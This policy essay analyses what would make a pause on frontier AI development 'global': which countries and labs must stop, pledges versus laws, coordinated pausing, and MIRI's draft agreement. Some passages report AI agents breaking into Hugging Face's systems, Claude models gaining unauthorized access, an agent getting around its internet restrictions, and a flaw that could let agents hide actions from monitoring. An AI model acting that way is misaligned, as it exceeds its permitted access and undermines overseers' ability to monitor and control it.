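| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Not global, because no Chinese lab has stopped | Global |
| Anthropic, Moonshot | Global, if one lab per country is enough | Not global, because three of the top four carry on |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot | Global, if one Chinese lab is enough | Global |

The worldwide reading also makes the definition contradict itself. If Congress halted those four labs and China did nothing, the law would cover only one country and fail the requirement to cover two. But the pause would still count as global because the law would cover the world's top labs. As long as the leading labs are all American, the worldwide reading would let the United States declare a global pause alone, which the two-country minimum is supposed to prevent.

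Ranking labs by output wouldn't reliably fix this. According to Data Party THU, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. A top three would include a Chinese company, Alibaba, but leave out Anthropic, which had the best model in the world by June 2026.

### How many labs in each country

The per-country reading still doesn't specify how many labs have to stop. One lab per country is the easiest condition to meet, but it would mean little because the lead changes so often. In Epoch's data, the worldwide lead passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times from March 2025 to June 2026, and Google's lead in the spring of 2025 lasted 16 days. If only the leader stopped, one of its American rivals would probably pass it within months.

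The Chinese lead changes even faster. Between 31 March and 16 July 2026, the best Chinese score passed from Moonshot to Alibaba, then to Z.ai, back to Moonshot, back to Alibaba, and back to Moonshot. Some margins were tiny (Moonshot regained the lead in April by 0.15 points), so a few of the changes may be noise. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier champions with China's rotating cast of dozens, and the changes still fit that contrast. If one Chinese lab halted, China would lose a smaller share of its AI effort than the US would if one American lab halted.

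Requiring every lab to stop is too strict, because any developer that kept training could prevent the pause from counting as global. Bloomberg Intelligence counted more than 1,100 large language models on the Chinese market, the Business Times reported.

A better condition would cover every lab that trails the best lab in its country by no more than a stated time. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points and a six-month lag equals 7. The table applies these limits to the scores as of 1 September 2026.

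| Which labs must stop | American labs | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | Anthropic | Moonshot |
| Those within three months of the best | Anthropic, OpenAI | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Those within six months of the best | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Each lab's lag has to be measured from the best model in its own country. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were within three months of the world's best model, so measuring from that model with a three-month limit would again produce a list of only American labs.

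The limit should probably be at least as long as the pause. A lab four months behind the leader could catch up during a six-month halt if it kept up the usual pace, so it should have to stop too. A lab that relies on following others might not keep up that pace, but it is safer to include one lab too many.

Any cutoff produces some arbitrary results. Meta missed the six-month list by about a third of a point, well within the index's margin of error, and by November it was ahead of every Chinese lab on Artificial Analysis's ranking. ByteDance has no model in Epoch's September data, though it has far more computing power than most startups and its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users. A lab with no score isn't necessarily far behind, so the rule would need some way to add labs that nobody has tested.

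### Labs that are hard to place

Google DeepMind is an American-owned lab run from London, and Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If those models counted as British, the UK would have been the leading AI country for three weeks in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro had the top score. The UK might also have displaced China from second place in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 that month, according to Mantell and Stewart, well above the 157 scored by China's Kimi K3. In that case, a pause by the United States and the UK could count as global while every Chinese lab kept training.

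Ranking labs by the home country of the parent company avoids this result, but it leaves open whether an American pause would bind the staff in London. If the American rule stopped only work done on American soil, Google could move a project to Britain and keep training there, even though the lab would count as covered. A lab should count as covered only if the rule applies to its frontier work everywhere.

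A secret state project is harder to deal with. If a government trained a model for its own use and never released it, the model would be missing from Epoch's index, Artificial Analysis's ranking and Stanford's count, and the country could be further ahead than anyone outside knew. Chip totals might give a clue, but the smuggling through Malaysia suggests they have gaps too. The definition can at least require a national pause to bind the state's own projects, which a pledge by companies would leave out.

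### Fixing the list or updating it

The ranking can also change during a pause. If American and Chinese labs stop releasing better models, their scores stay the same while others catch up. Mistral was about 15 points behind Kimi K3 in September, so at the frontier's usual pace it would need nearly 13 months to match Kimi K3's score. France would then be about to replace China as one of the two leading countries.

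If the list is fixed at the start, the United States and China know what they have to do, and a forecaster can settle a question about the pause without redoing the ranking. But the pause would still count as global even if a French lab took the lead. If the list is updated continuously, the pause would stop counting as global as soon as France moved into second place, even though neither the United States nor China had broken its rules.

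Reviews at set intervals are a reasonable compromise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside an agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building the facilities to use them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before a country leaves the agreement. The same reasoning suggests checking the list of countries about every four months.

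Labs need a different rule, because a lab that pauses will tend to fall down the ranking. If it then dropped off the list, it could start training again without affecting whether the pause was global. It would be better if reviews could add labs but never remove them. Every lab on the original list would have to stay paused, and any other lab in the two countries that came within the stated lag would have to stop too.

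## Covering countries or covering labs

Under the two-power definition, a pause can cover a leading country in two ways. The government can restrict everyone who trains advanced AI in its jurisdiction, or the country's top labs can choose to stop. Either could halt the same training runs on the same day, but a law also binds developers outside the top labs, and a pledge is much easier to end.

A national law applies even to companies founded after it passes. If researchers left a paused lab to start a competitor, the law would bind the new company, but the old lab's pledge would not. A pledge also doesn't bind existing rivals, so a lab that pauses alone may just lose its lead to them.

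But a country's law may apply only within its borders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI built Astra, its flagship model, with more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate data center site. A ban on large training runs in the United States would still have let OpenAI train Astra on rented chips abroad, whereas a pledge by OpenAI not to train such a model would have applied anywhere. Congress could instead bind American companies wherever they train, but American inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter a data center abroad.

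A lab can withdraw a pledge at any time. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related complaint about Amodei's plan for outside monitors at Anthropic. Amodei compared them to banking regulators, but Karpf replies that those regulators work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei, despite his worries, hasn't delayed Anthropic's stock market listing.

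Karpf's point seems right for a long pause, which would cost a lab more every month. For a short one, a lab's own decision is faster than legislation. In September, OpenAI went from a security incident to a broad halt in about five days, and Congress rarely passes anything that fast.

### Coordinated pausing

Labs could also make their pauses depend on each other's test results. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that all frontier developers should pause related work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. The scheme has five steps:

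1. A developer or an outside auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure from the developer, from a public announcement or through a third party, and pause their own work on similar models.
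4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

This differs from the 2023 open letter's moratorium because the pause has no fixed length and might never begin. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be, or which models count as "similar". Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations fails a test while a rival is training one with 2 × 10^26. The rival would carry on if "similar" means within a factor of two in training compute, but would stop if it means within a factor of ten.

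Chinese labs would have particular trouble with the second and third steps because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and a developer can't restrict access to a model that anyone could download. Alaga and Schuett therefore say participants should not release frontier models openly. To join in full, Chinese labs would have to give up a practice their government encourages. Euronews reported that Xi Jinping urged countries in July to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

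Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Basis | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | None | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Contract between developers | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
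| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

They prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, and find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it might be both effective and achievable. A contract between developers would not guarantee a pause, since a developer could refuse and pay the penalty. Using several auditors instead of one would create a different problem, because a lab that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

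Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, a regulator might treat them as a cartel, whatever their reasons. Alaga and Schuett report concerns that a pausing agreement would violate American and European antitrust law, though they are not antitrust experts and don't try to settle the question. They suggest that each developer could sign separately with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries. A law requiring the pause should largely avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying a regulator rather than making a deal with each other.

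None of the Forum's four founders is Chinese. If they adopted the scheme and one of their models failed a test, the resulting pause would not be global under the two-power definition. For it to be global, the top Chinese labs would have to join or China would have to impose a similar requirement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped afterwards. OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment".

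OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products were continuing. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to examine its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused the higher-risk reinforcement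 learning environments for those models. (An environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores the model's attempts.) By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

Some press coverage made Anthropic's pause sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company had "paused training of unreleased models". Anthropic said only that it had paused the riskier environments, so its other training presumably continued. That would also explain how Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) could report in mid-August that Anthropic thought its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

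Earlier, in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. This was closer to maintenance than to a pause, because a lab can keep training on the tasks it already has.

The summer's events resembled the voluntary version of coordinated pausing. One lab disclosed a serious failure, and Anthropic then stopped some similar work. But Anthropic had no duty to respond, and it stopped after finding failures of its own. Each lab also decided for itself when to resume.

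OpenAI's September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. It also said it would never resume training the model involved.

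The length of this pause depends on which halt one counts. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September, so the broad halt seems to have lasted about six days.

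OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still on. If a Chinese lab had paused from 5 to 20 October, the two pauses would have appeared to overlap, and someone might have declared a global pause although OpenAI was training the whole time. The August pause had a similar problem, because OpenAI revealed it only after the two weeks were over and gave no start date.

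Outsiders also had little way to check whether OpenAI had met its own conditions. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

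### Promises and appeals

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its 2023 commitment to pause or delay new models (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it must have as its models improve. Anthropic argued that it is dangerous for one developer to pause while others carry on.

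The original promise never stopped any training because its condition was never met, and the February change didn't stop any either. But the change shows how little a pledge guarantees. If a pause had counted as global partly because of Anthropic's pledge, it could have stopped counting as global the day the company revised its policy.

The July "Pacing the Frontier" letter also didn't halt anything. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, asking the US government to help pace the industry. Employees can't commit their employers, though Anthropic said some of its senior leaders had signed. Anthropic later endorsed a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. The word "lawful" may reflect the competition problem that Alaga and Schuett described three years earlier.

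In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps, summarized in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. First, frontier labs would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their work. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible.

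Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted the plan's first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can report a dangerous training run, but their presence doesn't stop it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay. He thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could delay releasing new capabilities to the public.

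Even if every lab in the democratic world halted training at Amodei's second step, no Chinese lab would have stopped, so the pause would not be global under the two-power definition. Only the third step could change that, and early reactions were discouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown. He also quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

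*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. In it, Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which is the most recent halt by a leading lab as of early December.

No Chinese lab is known to have joined any of these halts, so none was global under the two-power definition. The halts came closer to covering the American side. In the table, America's top labs are Anthropic and OpenAI, the two within three months of the country's best model on 1 September.

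| Event in 2026 | Did frontier training stop? | Did it cover America's top labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy change, February | No | No |
| Employees' letter, July | No | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's halts, July and August | Some reinforcement learning | Possibly, if the halts overlapped and a partial halt is enough |
| Amodei's first essay, September | No | No |
| OpenAI's halt, September | Most or all work on its best models | No, only OpenAI |
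| Anthropic's delay, disclosed in November | Pretraining of its next model | No, only Anthropic |

If the top Chinese labs had also paused some reinforcement learning in early August, the pauses together would arguably have counted as a global pause, even though nobody had coordinated them and the public would have learned of the American part only afterwards.

### A halt in California

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Suppose the state banned frontier training by any company based there, and Chinese labs had already stopped. The United States would not be covered as a country, because a lab in Texas could still train frontier models. But covering a country's top labs also meets the definition, and the California law might cover all of those.

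Whether the law was enough would depend on where the list of top labs ends. It would be enough under the three-month limit, but a six-month limit adds Google and xAI. If xAI had its headquarters in another state, the American side would fail under the six-month limit, and the pause would not be global because of where one company is based.

The law would also have to cover training that the companies do outside the state. OpenAI, for example, has joined a data center project of about eight gigawatts in southern Ohio. If California banned large training runs only in data centers within the state, OpenAI could still train in Ohio. A ban on large training runs by Californian companies anywhere would cover Ohio, but the companies could challenge it in court for regulating work in other states, or move their headquarters. Applying the law to every developer that sells AI to Californians would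 make moving less useful, since few labs would want to lose those customers.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, by requiring labs to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. So at least one leading lab accepts that a state may regulate training, although requiring labs to monitor training is far milder than ordering them to stop it.

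Congress could end a Californian halt by passing a federal law that overrides, or preempts, state AI rules. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption. But a state law that stopped most of the country's leading labs would give Congress a much stronger reason to intervene than existing state rules do.

It still seems right to count the California law as covering the top labs, provided it reaches every lab on the list wherever the lab trains. It would stop the same frontier work as a national law, and the state could punish a company that broke it, which nobody can do with a voluntary pledge. But the law would not bind the federal government, so if Washington were running its own frontier project, the American side should not count as covered.

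### Halting one kind of training run

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly partial, so it matters whether a pause on one kind of training run counts as a pause on advanced AI development. If every top lab in the United States and China halted reinforcement learning for three months while pretraining continued, the pause would cover the right labs at the same time, but a lot of frontier work would carry on.

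The delay to new models would depend on when the halt began. Suppose a lab needs four months to pretrain a model and two months for reinforcement learning. If the halt began on the first day of pretraining, it would end a month before the lab needed reinforcement learning, and the model would arrive on schedule. If the halt began just as pretraining ended, the model would be three months late. Even then, the lab could use the chips for something else. Alaga and Schuett mention advice that developers should plan which other projects will use the computing power a pause leaves idle.

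The simplest solution is to name the halted work and call this case "a global pause on reinforcement learning" for frontier models. It should be called a global pause on AI development only if labs following its rules could not finish a model more capable than the best existing one. This condition concerns what the rules allow, so a pause could meet it without lasting long enough to delay anything.

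A halt on all reinforcement learning for frontier models would probably pass, because labs now depend on that stage to make models good at long and difficult tasks. A halt like Anthropic's in the summer would fail, because a lab could still finish a better model using its lower-risk environments. OpenAI's August pause would also fail, because it applied to models "intended for deployment". Under that rule, a lab could finish a stronger model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one.

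The scope of OpenAI's September pause is less clear because the company's wording was ambiguous. If "with tool-use" described only the last item in "training, evaluation, and inference", all training of its most capable models stopped. If it described all three, pretraining may have continued, since it doesn't involve tools. The company later said that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which suggests the narrower halt. Either version would probably pass the stricter test, because OpenAI could not have finished a better model without reinforcement learning.

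## Whether two countries are enough

A pause that covers only the United States and China leaves more than 190 other countries free to carry on. The case that it would still halt frontier progress worldwide has three premises:

1. Frontier capability is concentrated in the two countries.
2. Developers elsewhere depend on the two countries' chips, models and published research.
3. Those developers would therefore need longer to catch up than the pause lasts.

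The first premise is mostly right for now. The second holds better for chips than for models, and nobody can judge the third without knowing how long the pause would last.

### How concentrated the frontier is

Mistral, the best developer outside the two countries, was about 13 months behind the American frontier in April 2026, so the first premise holds for finished models. It seems to hold for people too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds up the people credited on six leading models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, and gets 2,708. American or Chinese companies made all six. Some labs, such as Anthropic, don't publish enough detail to count, so the draft estimates that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers in total.

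The number who could lead such a project may be much smaller. The draft cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model. A group that small is fairly easy to track, but even a few departures would matter. If 15 of them moved to France, it would gain about a tenth of the group.

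Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China. China has stayed within several months of the frontier with that 10% and whatever its labs rent abroad, so the other countries together probably have enough chips to do the same. But no single country has all of those chips, and American companies may own or rent many of them. If the pause also bound those companies abroad, they could not use these chips for frontier training.

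### What outsiders get from the two countries

Chips are the hardest thing for a developer the pause doesn't cover to replace. According to the MIRI draft, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce these processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft, claims that about three factories make all of the processors, though he admits that the number is speculative and hard to test.

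With so few suppliers, governments could cut outsiders off, but a pause on training doesn't do this by itself. Nvidia could still sell to a French lab after American and Chinese labs stopped training, and it might have more chips to spare if its biggest customers needed fewer. To withhold chips, the US government would have to add export controls and get help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which has to take part for a pause to meet the two-power definition. China's growing chip industry could also supply outsiders if the Chinese government let it.

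Models are much harder to withhold. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, and the MIRI draft accepts that nobody can prevent this. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was nearly six months behind the American frontier on 1 September. A French lab that built on K3 that day could in a sense have started six months behind rather than 13. It would still have lacked some of the know-how needed to build K3's successor, so its true lag would have been between the two figures.

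Labs elsewhere could also train on the outputs of models they can't download, if American labs stopped training but kept selling access to their best models. The two countries could prevent some of this by cutting off foreign customers, but most pause proposals don't restrict sales.

Published research, like published models, can't be taken back. A pause could stop new papers, however, and that might slow outsiders considerably. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind without American labs to follow, which suggests how much followers gain when the leader keeps advancing. China has many strong labs, so weaker outsiders might be slowed even more. But even during a pause, the leaders' earlier work would show outsiders that models as good as theirs can be built and roughly how, so an outsider would have to find its own way only after passing them.

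### How long catching up would take

A simple model helps assess the third premise. If an outsider is *L* months behind when the frontier halts, the frontier took *L* months to cover that gap. An outsider moving at a fraction *r* of the frontier's former speed would therefore close it in *L*/*r* months.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured *r*, and the explanations in the second column are guesses at what might produce each value.

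| Outsider's speed (*r*) | What might produce it | Time to catch up from 12 months behind | Time to catch up from 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | The two countries withhold chips and model weights | 48 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | Outsiders can buy chips, but have fewer researchers and less money than the leaders had | 24 months | 12 months |
| 1 | Talent and money move to the outsider | 12 months | 6 months |

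The longer a pause is meant to last, the more slowly outsiders must progress for it to succeed. An outsider catches up before a pause of *P* months ends if *r* is greater than *L*/*P*. With *L* at 12, a six-month pause would fail only if the outsider moved more than twice as fast as the frontier ever did. A two-year pause would fail if *r* were above 0.5, and a ten-year pause if it were above 0.1.

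The MIRI draft roughly estimates that an American pause alone might buy around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the next closest actor would undermine a US–China agreement without global enforcement "likely in a couple of years". It doesn't state how fast it expects outsiders to move, but if the next actor starts 12 or 13 months behind, a couple of years implies an *r* of about a half.

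The model leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot. The most important is that *r* probably wouldn't stay constant. Suppose an outsider starts 12 months behind and closes only three months of the gap in the first year, because a shortage of chips and people limits it to a quarter of the old speed. If researchers and investors then arrive and *r* rises to 1, it closes the rest of the gap in another nine months. It catches up after 21 months, rather than the 48 it would need if *r* stayed at a quarter.

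The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited in the MIRI draft. At that rate, an outsider with enough chips for a run of 10^25 operations could match today's 10^26-operation models after about 25 months without buying more chips. The trend might slow if the labs that drove much of it were paused. It might also jump, because according to the same research, one invention, the transformer architecture behind current language models, contributed about two years' worth of progress.

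Other omissions make the pause look weaker than it might be. For example, the frontier might still advance slowly through work that the rules allow. If the frontier moved at a tenth of its old speed and the outsider at half the frontier's old speed, a 12-month gap would take 30 months to close, rather than the 24 it would take if the frontier stopped. The outsider would catch up later, but only because the pause hadn't completely stopped progress.

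An outsider that reaches the old frontier may also still be unable to build a dangerous system. If dangerous systems were another 12 months of normal progress beyond the frontier, an outsider at half speed would need four years to get there, and probably longer without anyone to follow. The MIRI draft says the distance from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear, so this extra delay could be large or negligible.

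Finally, the model has only one outsider, whereas several countries could pool their chips, and it assumes that neither covered country secretly keeps training.

### Money, researchers and data centers

Leakage is the movement of restricted work, people, money or chips to places the pause doesn't cover. In the model, it raises *r*.

In questions quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, AI policy writer Dean Ball asked advocates of a pause whether a US–China agreement would require the United States to impose capital controls, so that its investors couldn't fund chip factories, data centers or AI labs in third countries. He also asked whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and semiconductor engineers to keep them from joining projects abroad. Ball noted that both measures are common in autocratic regimes. His questions also included whether the agreement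 should instead cover every country that could host large data centers.

Full capital controls are probably unnecessary, because governments can restrict investment in particular industries. In *Outbound Investment Controls*, Schneider and Hauser (2023) discussed an American plan to screen investment in China's AI, quantum and semiconductor sectors, including how much the Chinese firms needed American venture capital. The same question applies here, because if an outsider could raise the money from its own government or from investors in the Gulf, screening American funds would slow it only a little. The rules would also have to apply to allies such as France, which would be a much bigger political step than applying them to China.

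Keeping researchers at home is harder for a democracy than for China, which has already shown some willingness to do it. *AI 161 part 2 every debate on AI* describes how Beijing obstructed Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, and warns that Chinese founders now have to worry about being unable to leave. An American government that confiscated passports would justifiably face lawsuits and a great deal of anger. It could forbid certain work instead, but it would need the new country's help to enforce that against someone who had already emigrated.

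Paying people to stay might work better. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers would cost more, but if the important ones number in the hundreds, the total would be small compared with what the labs already spend.

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues more broadly that a pause would push AI development underground and into countries with looser rules. Illegal labs in the paused countries could rent computing power abroad. Researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to leave, and some could work remotely instead of moving. Governments outside the pause would use the opportunity to promote their own AI industries, and as those industries got closer to the frontier, pressure would grow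 to end the pause quickly. Belrose thought a sudden end would be dangerous because labs could immediately use the better hardware built during the pause. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would improve sixteenfold over a ten-year pause.

Belrose presented these as predictions and expected some of them to be wrong. They are also about a pause by one or more Western countries, with China presumably still racing. One commenter called this a straw man, arguing that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible and would help the least responsible developers. A pause that covered China would remove the most obvious place for AI work to move.

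But part of Belrose's argument still holds. More countries could build powerful AI than are near the frontier today, because a pause gives every other government a reason to try. Even friendly countries have this incentive, as France showed when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 while the existing nuclear powers were observing a moratorium. In the model's terms, the value of *r* measured before a pause may be a poor guide to its value afterwards.

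The outsider might also be less careful than the labs that stopped, and a pause longer than *L*/*r* months could leave that outsider with the world's best AI. The two countries could avoid this by resuming in time, but then the outsider's progress would effectively determine when the pause ended.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed reply to these objections is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It states that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective, and gives the United States and China the job of bringing the others in.

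The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would join the agreement and might later get seats on the council. The draft sets three levels of control on training:

- Runs above 10^24 operations are banned.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
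- Smaller runs need no permission.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the House bill and below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The draft sets this strict limit partly to allow for improvements in training methods. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 operations.

To enforce these limits, members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running well, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so somebody could secretly do a small run on an undeclared cluster, but a banned run would take much longer.

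Chips are easy to find only when many are in one place. Scher noted that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them draws as much as a sizable town. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies would probably be able to find sites with about 10,000 chips and might or might not find sites with 1,000, while detection could become quite difficult below 100. An outsider trying to reach the frontier would probably need a site large enough for agencies to find, at least until training required much less computing power.

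The table compares the draft's main measures against leakage with the gaps they leave.

| What might leak | What the draft requires | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members may not fund prohibited research | Money from countries that haven't joined |
| Researchers | Members penalize prohibited research at home, and the agreement provides for interviews and job monitoring | Researchers who emigrate to a country outside the agreement |
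| Chips | Members track new AI chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to non-members | Chips that non-members already have, and smuggled ones |
| Remote work | Each member must stop its part of a project that is split between countries | Projects entirely outside the membership |

The last row covers one of Belrose's cases. If a company in one member country hired somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work done in its own country.

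These rules also partly answer Ball's question about passports. If chips are available only in monitored facilities, researchers who move abroad will have almost nowhere to find the computing power for frontier work, so governments have less reason to stop them from leaving. The rules work better for this purpose as more countries join, which supports Ball's suggestion that the agreement should cover everywhere with the capacity for large data centers.

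The draft responds to Ball's worry about autocratic methods by conceding that its monitoring could be abused and proposing safeguards such as narrow legal powers. Its main defense is that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the monitoring would. This argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is plausible and near. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting the surveillance of researchers for a much smaller benefit.

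### Countries that stay out

In its draft, MIRI expects nearly all countries to join once the two leaders have. Members could keep buying chips and running existing AI, while non-members would lose access to new hardware. If that failed, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would let any member sabotage a dangerous project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and the council would review the decision.

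The draft cites precedents for coercion, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites. But France, the third-place country in AI, has nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not. The United States and China would be very unlikely to bomb a data center outside Paris, and France wouldn't believe a threat to do so. The draft acknowledges that permanent members of the Security Council, which include France, will join only if the agreement suits their interests.

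Denying chips to France would be more realistic, but the machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands, which is also in the European Union. So the two powers would have to bargain with Europe rather than give it orders, and they might have to offer a seat on the council or a share of whatever AI services the agreement still allowed.

Weaker countries would be easier to pressure, but pressure doesn't always work. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea signed, withdrew and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. Stopping all but four countries would count as a success for most purposes, but the MIRI draft assumes that a single superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic, so it would need a better record than the nuclear treaty.

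Chips also get past existing controls. *AI 161 part 2 every debate on AI* reports that a major chip smuggler was caught, and relays a proposal to require licenses for exports to Southeast Asia. Catching one smuggler doesn't reveal how many others there are. Tracking every chip from the factory should work better than searching for chips that have disappeared, but it can't recover those already in unknown hands.

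Research is probably the hardest part to control. Scher called verifying research bans one of the plan's weak points, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on better training methods without anyone noticing. A secret discovery of this kind would make the chips outside the agreement more useful, possibly with little warning.

Even so, starting with two countries seems right. In July 2026, Ball, by then at OpenAI, supported the employees' letter on pacing the frontier. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes him saying that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", since other countries would follow such a commitment. This fits with his earlier questions if the two countries are only a start. The others can join later, but they have to join, or lose access to chips, before one of them catches up.

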